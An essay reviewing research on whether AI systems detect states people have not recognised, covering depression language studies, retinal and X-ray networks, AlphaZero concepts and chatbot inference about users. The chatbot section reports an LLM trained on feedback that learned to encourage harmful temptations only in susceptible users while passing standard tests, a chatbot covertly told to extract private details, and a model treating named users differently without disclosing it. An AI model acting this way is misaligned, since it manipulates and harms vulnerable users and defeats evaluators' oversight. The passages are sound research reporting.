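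In dementia research, the high accuracy figures come from people who are already ill. *Artificial Intelligence for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* reports that systems can tell the speech of Alzheimer's patients from that of healthy people with 83% to 90% accuracy. Predicting who will develop the disease is harder. Each year, 10–25% of people with mild cognitive impairment progress to Alzheimer's disease, and according to *Survival analysis of spontaneous speech for predicting mild cognitive impairment-to-dementia conversion*, researchers still have limited ability to identify them in advance. Sparse speech and trouble finding words are also ambiguous signs, because *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer's disease* lists depression and normal ageing among their other causes. Depression research has the same gap between detection and prediction. ReachMD's *Emerging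 AI Tools in Psychiatry* (2026) describes a system that was over 91% accurate on women's WhatsApp voice messages, but the depressed women in that study already had a diagnosis.

The AUCs for predicting later depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts were therefore about the same in the recent studies as in 2018, but this doesn't mean that progress has stopped. The children's study tried to predict outcomes years ahead, not months, and a child may lose a parent or change schools in that time, which an interview at age ten can't reveal. The language models were also small or old compared with the best ones available in late 2026, which might extract more information from the same words.

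### Whether the people were unaware

All of these predictions use the date when something became visible to researchers, and a person may know about a state long before then. In the Facebook study, that date was when a diagnosis code first appeared in one health system's records. Eichstaedt and colleagues acknowledge that the code may only record a patient's own report of a history of depression. If someone had lived with depression for ten years and mentioned it during a visit for a broken wrist, identifying them from their earlier posts would count as a successful prediction.

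Another problem with the study is that its comparison group would include patients who were depressed without knowing it and never received a diagnosis. If the system flagged such a patient, the researchers would have to count the flag as an error, even though this is the kind of case that would show that language can reveal an unrecognised state.

The breakup researchers did not ask people what they knew at the time. UT Austin News quotes Seraj as saying that a breakup seems to affect people's lives "even before people are aware" that it will happen, but this is an inference from the dates. Much of what the researchers report suggests that people were aware. Their own article begins with people who keep quiet about their doubts about a relationship: "They probably think they can hide their feelings pretty easily." These people know about their feelings but don't disclose them. Seraj also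 interprets the change in language as a sign that someone is thinking or working through something, and people who are working through a problem usually know they have one. Those who ended the relationship themselves had presumably considered doing so first.

Hardly anyone knows three months ahead when their relationship will end, but they may still know that they are miserable in it, and the misery could be what changed their use of pronouns. A related problem arises with the children, because a child who develops anxiety at 15 may have had only a raised risk of it at 10.

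*Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims* (Biester, Pennebaker and Mihalcea, 2022) compared more than 5,000 people who announced a depression diagnosis on Reddit with similar users. Before the announcement, their language expressed increasing anxiety and sadness. A system that detected this would have done so before the announcement, but possibly not before the person knew they were depressed, since they must have learned of the diagnosis before posting about it.

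### Models, friends and the person's own view

A more direct approach is to compare a model's judgment of people with their judgment of themselves. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used personality questionnaires from 86,220 volunteers and the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. Predictions from the likes had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.49 for judgments by Facebook friends.

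The computer beat the friends, but it could not have beaten the volunteers, because the researchers scored it against the volunteers' own answers. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people are depressed, and 8 of those 20 don't know it. A perfect model flags all 20. If researchers score it against what people say, they count 8 correct flags as mistakes and give it 92%. A worse model, which finds only the 12 people who already know, scores 100%.

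In Touro University's *AI Detects Suicide Risk Missed by Standard Assessments* (2025), researchers had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess 164 people's spoken answers about themselves and their futures. Its assessments were better than standard tests at predicting how likely the participants thought they were to attempt suicide. The participants already knew about the risk that the tests missed, since they had reported it themselves.

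Youyou and her colleagues also compared the predictions with facts about people's lives, including drug use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's personality judgments predicted some of these better than the volunteers' own personality scores did. This comparison avoids scoring against self-report, but it doesn't show that the computer found anything the volunteers didn't know. People who take drugs know it and could say so if asked, but personality questionnaires don't include that question, so the computer outperformed the questionnaire but not necessarily the volunteers' knowledge of themselves.

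The psychologist Simine Vazire has studied which things other people judge better about a person than that person does. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), 165 participants rated themselves, and friends and strangers rated them too. Vazire compared these ratings with measurements that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. She measured intelligence with an IQ test. To measure anxiety, she had participants give a stern experimenter a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and observers counted nervous movements in the recording (*Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, National Humanities Center, 2010).

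Participants judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, but their friends were better at judging their intelligence and creativity. Vazire attributes this to people having better access to their own feelings but trouble being objective about qualities everyone wants. Participants and friends did equally well at judging talkativeness and assertiveness, which anyone can observe. In an earlier study, participants wore a sound recorder for four days, and their self-ratings were about as accurate overall as ratings by people close to them. The exceptions did not follow an obvious pattern. Participants knew better than their friends how much they argued, while their friends knew better how often they went to class.

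These results suggest that a model is unlikely to judge a person's moods better than the person does. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire advises trusting people about their own mental and emotional lives, and their friends about their best and worst characteristics. By this reasoning, a chatbot has a better chance of noticing that a user is condescending than that she is sad, because, like a friend, it sees only what she does. But Vazire measured lasting traits, not the gradual changes in mood that a person may miss.

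Her results also show that an observer can rank people well while being wrong about each of them. Friends rated the participants too favourably but were better than the participants at identifying who was more intelligent. An AUC measures only ranking, so a model could have a high AUC and still assign everyone a high probability of depression.

### Predicting more than the person reports

The decisive test is whether a model's reading predicts a later outcome after researchers have taken the person's own report into account. They need the reading, the person's answer to a direct question at the same time, and an outcome that depends on neither. They can then fit an equation such as

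log-odds of the outcome = a + b × (person's report) + c × (model's reading),

and check whether including the last term improves predictions for people they didn't use to fit it. If c is zero, the reading may be accurate, but it adds nothing to what the person would have said. In terms of mutual information, the requirement is I(R, z | S) > 0: the model's internal state R must carry information about the person's state z that is not already in the self-report S.

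*Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* comes close to this test. In two studies, with 179 and 288 people, participants spent less than ten minutes answering neutral questions in writing and filled in a standard depression questionnaire, which they repeated three weeks later. The researchers tested whether the emotional tone of the answers predicted the second score after controlling for the first score, age, gender and education. According to Neuroscience News, ratings of tone by people and by ChatGPT predicted who would get worse, and traditional word counts did less well. The suicide study passed a similar test. Its language scores improved on the standard questionnaires, and among people whom a questionnaire rated low-risk but the language method rated high-risk, 75% later reported suicidal thoughts.

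These people may have known what their language revealed. Someone may give reassuring answers to a questionnaire because they don't want to discuss suicide. The suicide researchers list both reluctance and lack of insight as weaknesses of self-report, but their test cannot separate the two.

The other reason is that questionnaires are imprecise. Suppose that everyone knows exactly how low they feel, but a short questionnaire captures 50% of the variation between people. Suppose also that a language measure captures 25% on its own, and that the errors in the two are unrelated. Together they capture about 57%, so the language measure adds 7 percentage points even though everyone is fully aware of their state. If the questionnaire captured 80%, the language measure would add only a little over 1 point. An improvement over self-report is therefore necessary evidence of an unrecognised state,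 but it isn't sufficient unless the researchers have asked people thoroughly.

A convincing study of people like the woman who wakes at four in the morning would ask them directly, in private and more than once, whether they think they are depressed. In the same week, a clinician who has not seen their messages or the model's scores would interview them. Among the people who said no every time, the researchers would test whether the model gives higher scores to those the clinician finds depressed. Following these people for several months would also show how many come to agree with the clinician. Some of those who said no would still be hiding what they knew, but repeated private questions should reduce their number. None of the studies above combines all of these steps.

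### When people hear the reading

Asking the woman whether the model's finding is right would not be a good test, because hearing the finding might lead her to agree. Almost anyone who looks back over a month for signs of depression can find some bad nights and cancelled plans. A sincere and detailed explanation of why the finding fits would not be good evidence either, since people in the experiment with the swapped photographs gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

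Telling people their readings can also distort the later outcome. Seraj and colleagues suggest that a journaling app could alert users whose language shows extreme distress. If a user takes the alert to her doctor, and the doctor diagnoses depression partly because of it, the alert has helped cause the diagnosis that is counted as the system's success. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the readings sealed until they have measured the outcome. To estimate the size of this effect, they can instead reveal the readings to a random half of the participants, then compare the outcomes of people in each half who had the same reading.

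The evidence that people adopt such readings is mixed. In her essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire reports that she and her colleagues had so far failed to change people's views of themselves by showing them how others saw them. Small amounts of feedback had little effect. This suggests that a single remark from a chatbot may have little effect too, but the work concerned personality, on which people have had decades to form an opinion, and someone who consults a chatbot every day can receive much more feedback.

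Biester and colleagues found that after Reddit users announced a depression diagnosis, their language showed fewer signs of distress, closer to the level of other users. If taking on the label had made people feel worse, we would expect these signs to increase. But the users chose when to make the announcement. They may have done it at their lowest point, or just as treatment was beginning to work, and their language would then have improved anyway.

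Even if only a minority of people believed their readings, it would matter, because so many readings are wrong. In the example with 1,000 people, the system wrongly flagged 180. If a quarter of them believed it, 45 people would wrongly think they were depressed, about as many as the 44 the system correctly identified. The risk may be greater for children, who are still forming a view of themselves. A reviewer of the study by Antonacci and colleagues asked them to discuss stigma and the effects of labelling. At the study's cut-offs, more than six in ten of the children the system flagged had no mood or anxiety disorder at the follow-up.

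## Medical images and chess: networks that held knowledge experts lacked

Medical images are a better test than moods of whether a network can detect something people can't, because researchers seldom have a firm record of someone's mood to check the network's answers against. Hospitals do record a patient's sex, for example, so researchers can compare a network's answer with the record and ask specialists to judge the same image.

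### Sex in photographs of the eye

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina, its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists study these photographs for signs of disease, but they had no known way to tell a patient's sex from them. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. Most came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The AUC for sex was 0.97 on new patients from both EyePACS (999 people) and UK Biobank (12,026 people). The AUC for smoking was only 0.71.

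Poplin's team did not test ophthalmologists on the same task, but Delavari and colleagues later did. *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex* (Bownds, 2023) reports that the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people without their expertise.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in a journal letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then trained a network on 175,825 Biobank photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93, as reported in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Some of what it had learned was probably specific to Biobank's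 patients or cameras, but the rest was enough to outperform the ophthalmologists.

### The search for the features

To find out what the networks were responding to, Poplin and colleagues produced heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most influence a prediction. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 heatmaps for each prediction without knowing what the prediction was. For sex, they agreed that 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc and 71% the blood vessels. But the maps came from separate, smaller networks, not the ones that had achieved 0.97. Heatmaps also show only which part of the eye matters, and researchers disagree even about that. Korot's network relied on the area around the fovea, the small pit that gives sharp central vision, while another team's relied on the optic disc.

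Yamashita and colleagues identified sex with 77.9% accuracy by combining measurements that people can make of colour, the shape of the optic disc and the paths of blood vessels. Their paper, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, prompted the letter by Dieck's team. Women's eyes were greener and bluer in the photographs, with a more oval disc and one artery running closer to the fovea, according to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*. These differences don't account for an AUC of 0.97.

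*Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes using a network to suggest features and then testing those features without it. The researchers trained a network to predict sex from 4,746 photographs, studied its heatmaps for ideas about how the sexes might differ, and measured the features they had thought of. They then confirmed some of the differences in 400 new photographs. Testing on new photographs matters because anyone who looks at enough heatmaps will see patterns, some of them accidental.

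Delavari and colleagues then taught ophthalmologists to judge sex from the photographs. The ophthalmologists' scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations, and Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that non-experts improved too. This figure measures the gain relative to the spread of scores, so it doesn't show how often people were right. If scores typically varied by 5 percentage points, the gain would be about 13 points. Still, the ophthalmologists had looked at such photographs throughout their careers without noticing a difference they could learn to see.

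Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026) describes a network trained to identify patients' sex from 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. The researchers matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, so the network could not rely on differences in those. Researchers still cannot fully explain how such networks identify sex, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a Japanese study from 2026, calls the features behind their predictions elusive.

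### Race in X-rays

Researchers have made even less progress explaining how networks identify race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Their three main collections contained chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients. AUCs ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and from 0.96 to 0.98 on patients from a different one. Networks also identified race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81). Radiologists generally assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from such images.

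The researchers then tested one explanation after another:

- **Build and disease.** Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together gave 0.65.
- **Bone density.** This differs on average between Black and White patients, but after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images, where bone shows up, the AUC was still about 0.95.
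- **Location.** In most cases, a network that saw only one ninth of the image did almost as well as one that saw all of it.
- **Fine detail.** The researchers filtered out the broad shapes until radiologists couldn't tell that they were looking at an X-ray, and the networks still performed well.

They could not isolate any feature that was responsible. One result suggests disease plays some part. A network trained on a set with equal proportions of each disease reached only 0.75, although balancing the set may also have left fewer images to learn from.

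Later studies suggest that the explanation lies in how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites one finding that race can be predicted just from the number of pixels of each shade of grey, and another that technical settings such as the angle of the X-ray contribute a great deal. Gichoya and colleagues had argued that local differences in practice were not the explanation, because their networks worked across hospitals. But that argument fails if many hospitals share the same differences.

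Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, automated the search. Their system compares two sets of X-rays, describes possible differences in words and checks which descriptions best separate the sets. They applied it to images that a network had confidently classified as White or Asian. It mostly found differences in medical devices, such as the position of a catheter tip, and lungs that looked more normal in the Asian group. Shen and colleagues conclude that networks predict race largely from such non-biological differences. This conclusion seems too strong, because their network was right only about 75% of the time and may have missed whatever the more accurate networks used. Also, a system that uses radiologists' vocabulary to describe differences is unlikely to find a faint texture for which radiologists have no word.

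### Trained to predict it, or picked up unasked

Poplin and Gichoya trained their networks on images labeled with the correct answers. Their results show that the images contain the information and that a network can learn to extract it, but a chatbot's developers don't train it to label its users' moods. A closer comparison is a network trained for another purpose, whose activations researchers then examine for information about sex or race.

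Sutariya and Petersen tested a network trained to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays. They kept the network fixed and trained a probe to predict race from its activations. The probe's AUC was 0.64 on the X-ray collection used in training and 0.62 on another. The networks trained to predict race had reached about 0.97 on the same two collections, although the studies selected their images and racial groups differently. Most of the information about race that a network can learn when trained to predict it was therefore missing from the diagnostic network's activations, or at least too hard for the probe to extract.

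Even an AUC of 0.64 doesn't show that training on diseases led the network to represent race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. According to Sutariya and Petersen, race was about as recoverable from disease networks as from a network trained on everyday photographs, which had no reason to learn about patients. Some information about race passes through almost any network that processes the image. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that medical systems appear to use race, but the comparison with the network trained on photographs suggests that they do so only slightly, if at all.

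Networks with broader training seem to pick up more. Developers train foundation models on large amounts of data for general use, as they do language models. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), Glocker's team found that such a model's activations differed by sex or race in ten of 12 comparisons. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared another foundation model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, on 480 chest X-rays. A simple classifier could recover patients' demographic details from the model's activations better than the radiologists could from the images. The comparison favoured the classifier, which had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice. Ophthalmologists improved greatly with practice at a similar task, so radiologists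 might too.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, trained by playing chess against itself, without any human games. It learned many of the concepts that human players use, and researchers could recover them from its activations with probes (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*). But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only concepts that somebody already has.

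Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one that it had rejected, and recorded the activations at every step of both. They then searched for a direction v that

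minimises ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t at every step t.

Here z⁺_t is the activation at step t of the preferred plan, and z⁻_t is the activation at the same step of the rejected plan. The condition requires the preferred plan to score at least as high along v at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small makes most of them zero, which removes irrelevant information. A working version must also rule out v = 0, which meets the condition trivially. Suppose the preferred plan's activations are (1, 3) and then (2, 4), and the rejected plan's are (1, 1) and then (3, 2). The direction (0, 1) compares the second entries and qualifies, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. The direction (1, 0) compares the first entries and fails at the second step, because 2 is less than 3.

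Many directions found this way are familiar ideas or apply to a single position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. For the concepts that passed, the early version improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

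The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in the activations produced by each set of games, and kept the direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave a closer match. This removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first filter, so 17 or 18 out of every 1,000 would pass both. A concept that some players knew could still pass the novelty filter if it was rare in the sample of human games.

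Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

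Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into moving a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's new position weakened Black's king enough for White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

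Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions would have helped rule this out, as the random positions did for the early version of AlphaZero.

### What changes when the hidden fact is a mood

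Networks predicted patients' sex and race from images in which specialists couldn't see either. But the patients in the photographs knew their own sex, and the race that networks predicted was the one patients had reported. Even the best players didn't know the chess concepts, but these are knowledge about a game, so a player who lacks one is not mistaken about himself.

Chess also provides a way to settle disagreements. The study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, but a grandmaster who doubts AlphaZero's solution can play the position out and see who wins. Similarly, an ophthalmologist can check a network's prediction from a new photograph against the patient's record. There is no such check when a user sincerely denies that she is sad.

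Schut and colleagues' method for finding concepts depends on AlphaZero's ranking of better and worse continuations. Ordinary conversations have no such ranking, so researchers who look for unnamed concepts in language models use other tools, including sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

Labels are also harder to get for unrecognised mental states. Poplin's networks learned from hundreds of thousands of patients whose sex was on record. Nobody has a comparable collection of people with unrecognised depression, because depression usually enters the records only after somebody has recognised it. A classifier trained on the writing of people who know they are depressed may fail on people who don't, since that knowledge may affect how they write. Retinal images avoid this problem because patients' knowledge of their sex has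 no effect on the retina.

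## What chatbots and recommendation systems reveal by their behaviour

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not let the public examine their chatbots' activations, so most outsiders have to rely on the chatbots' behaviour. They can ask a chatbot what it infers about somebody, or change one detail about a user and check whether its answers change. Many people also draw conclusions from their own experience, when a feed or an advertisement seems to reflect something about them that they had not yet noticed.

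### Guessing facts about strangers

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to guess each user's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a hook turn, and GPT-4 guesses that the writer is in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

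GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. Larger models guessed better than smaller ones of the same family, and GPT-4 is more than three years old, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

The researchers then used a commercial tool to blank out places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text without place names. Across the affected categories, its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the facts that human readers had found easiest, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on facts of medium difficulty, which readers had to reason out. For the medium-difficulty facts, GPT-4 seems to have relied more on phrasing and context than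 on explicit mentions.

This study can't show that a model detects anything people would miss, because the researchers supplied the correct answers. They read the same comments and wrote down what they could infer, with help from web searches and forum names. If GPT-4 correctly inferred something they had overlooked, they had no label to score it against. The commenters also knew their own ages and home towns, so at most the models inferred facts that the commenters had not disclosed. The prompt also told the models to look for these facts, and a chatbot that can guess a user's income on request may not do so while answering a question about evening routines.

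In a second experiment, Staab and colleagues gave a GPT-4 chatbot a hidden instruction to find out its users' location, age and sex while making friendly conversation. Other instances of GPT-4 played the users and were told not to reveal these details. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. A chatbot that chooses its own questions can learn more about a person than a single message contains. If the woman who wakes at four in the morning didn't mention her appetite, it could ask what she had for dinner.

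Later work has moved beyond text. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how users react to such guesses, cites research on inferring private facts from images and personality from ordinary chats. *Through Their Eyes* (2025), which covers social media videos, notes that people often have a limited or inaccurate understanding of how AI systems draw inferences from their data. People who don't know what their words reveal can't choose to withhold it, so if they don't mention a fact, that doesn't mean they have concealed it.

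### Learning which users are susceptible

A chatbot can also learn to treat people differently without being told to assess them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to win approval from simulated users. A second language model simulated the users and rated each answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the answers that got a thumbs up, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

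In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved of encouragement to give in. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A calculation with invented figures shows why training can produce this. Suppose that ordinary users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time, while the susceptible 2% approve of sound advice 20% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. The approval rates for three possible chatbots are:

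- sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 78.8%
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.6%
- encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 80.2%

A chatbot gets the highest score only if it can tell the two groups apart, so the training favours a chatbot that estimates susceptibility, even though nobody asked it to.

The estimate also has to be fairly certain, because with these figures encouragement is worthwhile only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. The starting odds are 2 to 98, so the evidence must favour susceptibility by a factor of more than 49. The signal in the earlier example, 12 uses of "I" in 200 words, gave a factor of about 2.5.

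The simulated users provided much stronger cues. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a background description of each user, which was included in the chatbot's prompt. For the susceptible users, the researchers told Claude to imply that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues found that the targeting also emerged when these users were not called gullible, but the descriptions still differed between the two groups. The chatbot therefore learned to act on a written profile, which is much easier than noticing a vulnerability from the way someone talks about sleep.

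Still, people may not recognise their own susceptibility. Someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot may sincerely think she doesn't. The simulated users had no view of themselves that could be wrong, so the experiment can't distinguish a state that users don't recognise from one they just don't disclose.

Tests can easily miss a chatbot that treats some users differently. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model. If a tester tried the chatbot with 50 random users, there would be about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none of them were susceptible, and the tester would then see nothing wrong.

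### Recognising a name

In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether leading models already treat users differently depending on who they are. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model receives. They invented or copied email addresses for 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They also added a short note giving each person's name and profession.

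The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. Claude predicted its own behaviour in moral dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline requests. The questions were the same for every identity, so a consistent difference in the answers had to come from the identity.

With well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These average differences are small, but they were larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points. It treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often, but treated the linguist Emily Bender's as suspicious 14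 points more often than the average ordinary user's.

With so many identities and several outcomes, a few striking results would appear by luck. Zhong and colleagues allowed for this by measuring how much Claude's answers varied among the 70 ordinary identities. The drop in confidence for Askell was nearly eight times the standard deviation of that group, far too large to be luck. They then tested her identity on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

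The models seldom mentioned the user in their written reasoning. In the main run, another language model found a mention in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The true rate may be higher, because Anthropic provides only summaries of these Claude models' reasoning, and a summary can omit a mention.

These experiments tested what a model associates with a name supplied by the researchers. They did not test whether a model responds to a user's mood, but the same design could. Researchers could write two versions of the woman's request, one in which she wakes at four for no clear reason and one in which a neighbour's dog wakes her, and compare the model's advice.

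Suppose a chatbot suggests seeing a doctor in 45% of its replies to one version and 40% of its replies to the other. Researchers would need about 1,500 replies to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual statistical test. The woman could not detect it, because she has only one conversation.

### What ChatGPT saves about its users

ChatGPT can save short notes about a user, called memories, and draw on them in later conversations. These notes are a rare written record of some of what a product has inferred about a user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026, ACM Web Conference) analysed the chat histories of 80 regular users, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Of these users, 65 had at least one memory, and they had 2,050 in total.

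ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without a request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching the preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". This may have missed some requests, since the listed words are English and 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The search could also miss misspelled words. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a later study of health information in ChatGPT logs, accepted approximate matches to allow for typing errors and mixed languages, but found that matching too loosely counted questions like "do you remember the news?" as commands. A few missed requests would hardly change the 96% figure.

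Of the 2,050 memories, 52% contained something psychological. Most of these recorded a desire, such as wanting to make changes in one's life. Only 14% of the psychological memories, about 150, recorded an emotion. One noted that the user had been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in the users' own text. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history. The test is lenient because a long history contains most common words and because the researchers included earlier memories in the comparison. When they compared each memory with only the message that had triggered it, the average was 47%.

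Their other test is more informative. They had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from what the user had written:

| GPT-4o's judgment | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Not supported | 4% |

The inferences were often small. One user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. Another asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, an inference that GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some memories that looked unsupported may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o did not have access to.

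So ChatGPT was mostly recording mental states that people had described to it, and the memories provide little evidence about unrecognised ones. The memories are also filtered, because OpenAI's policy tells ChatGPT not to save passing details, or sensitive ones such as health information, unless the user asks. Even so, 35% of participants had some health information in their memories. But if the woman with the sleep problem found no note about depression in hers, the policy alone could explain why.

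The woman can read, correct or delete the memories in her list. She can't do this with an activation, which the app never displays and she couldn't interpret anyway. Deleting a memory removes a sentence from the input to later conversations but doesn't change the network. If she deletes a note about her sleep and then again mentions waking at four, the network can form the same estimate as before.

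### A feed that seemed to know first

*How did Netflix know I was gay before I did?* (House, 2023) describes an experience that seems closer to an unrecognised state. House, a BBC reporter, realised in her second year at university that she was bisexual. In the months before, Netflix had recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. According to PinkNews' *Netflix, Spotify and TikTok ‘knew journalist was bisexual before she did’* (2023), Spotify was also suggesting playlists it labelled "sapphic", and her TikTok feed was full of videos by bisexual creators.

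The systems may have had evidence, because someone who finishes certain films and abandons others leaves a record of what holds her attention, whether or not she has thought about why. But a recommendation system can use that record without estimating anyone's sexuality. Fortune (2016) reported that Netflix sorted viewers into clusters almost entirely by shared taste. A straight woman and a bisexual woman who enjoyed the same dramas could be in the same cluster and receive the same suggestions.

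Testing whether the recommendations carried information about sexuality would require comparing women who later came to see themselves as bisexual with women who didn't. Suppose that 5% of the women on a service later come to see themselves as bisexual, and that the service recommends lesbian storylines to 60% of them. If it also recommends them to 50% of the other women, a recommendation raises the probability that a woman will come to see herself as bisexual from 5% to only 5.9%. If it recommends them to just 2% of the others, the probability rises to 61%. House's story would be the same in both cases, because it contains no information about women who got the recommendations but didn't come to see themselves as bisexual.

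Such women have no reason to write an article, but those with a story to tell have produced a small genre. Xtra, a Canadian LGBTQ magazine, lists headlines such as "TikTok's algorithms knew I was bi before I did". A service with millions of viewers would produce many cases like these even if its recommendations were random.

Hindsight makes a single case look stronger than it is. Once a woman knows she is bisexual, she will more readily remember that Netflix offered her a series with a lesbian couple than that it offered her crime dramas in the same week. The recommendations may also have helped to cause the realisation they seem to have predicted, much as an app's alert can lead to a diagnosis. Another headline on Xtra's list, "TikTok made me (realize I was) gay", describes this kind of influence.

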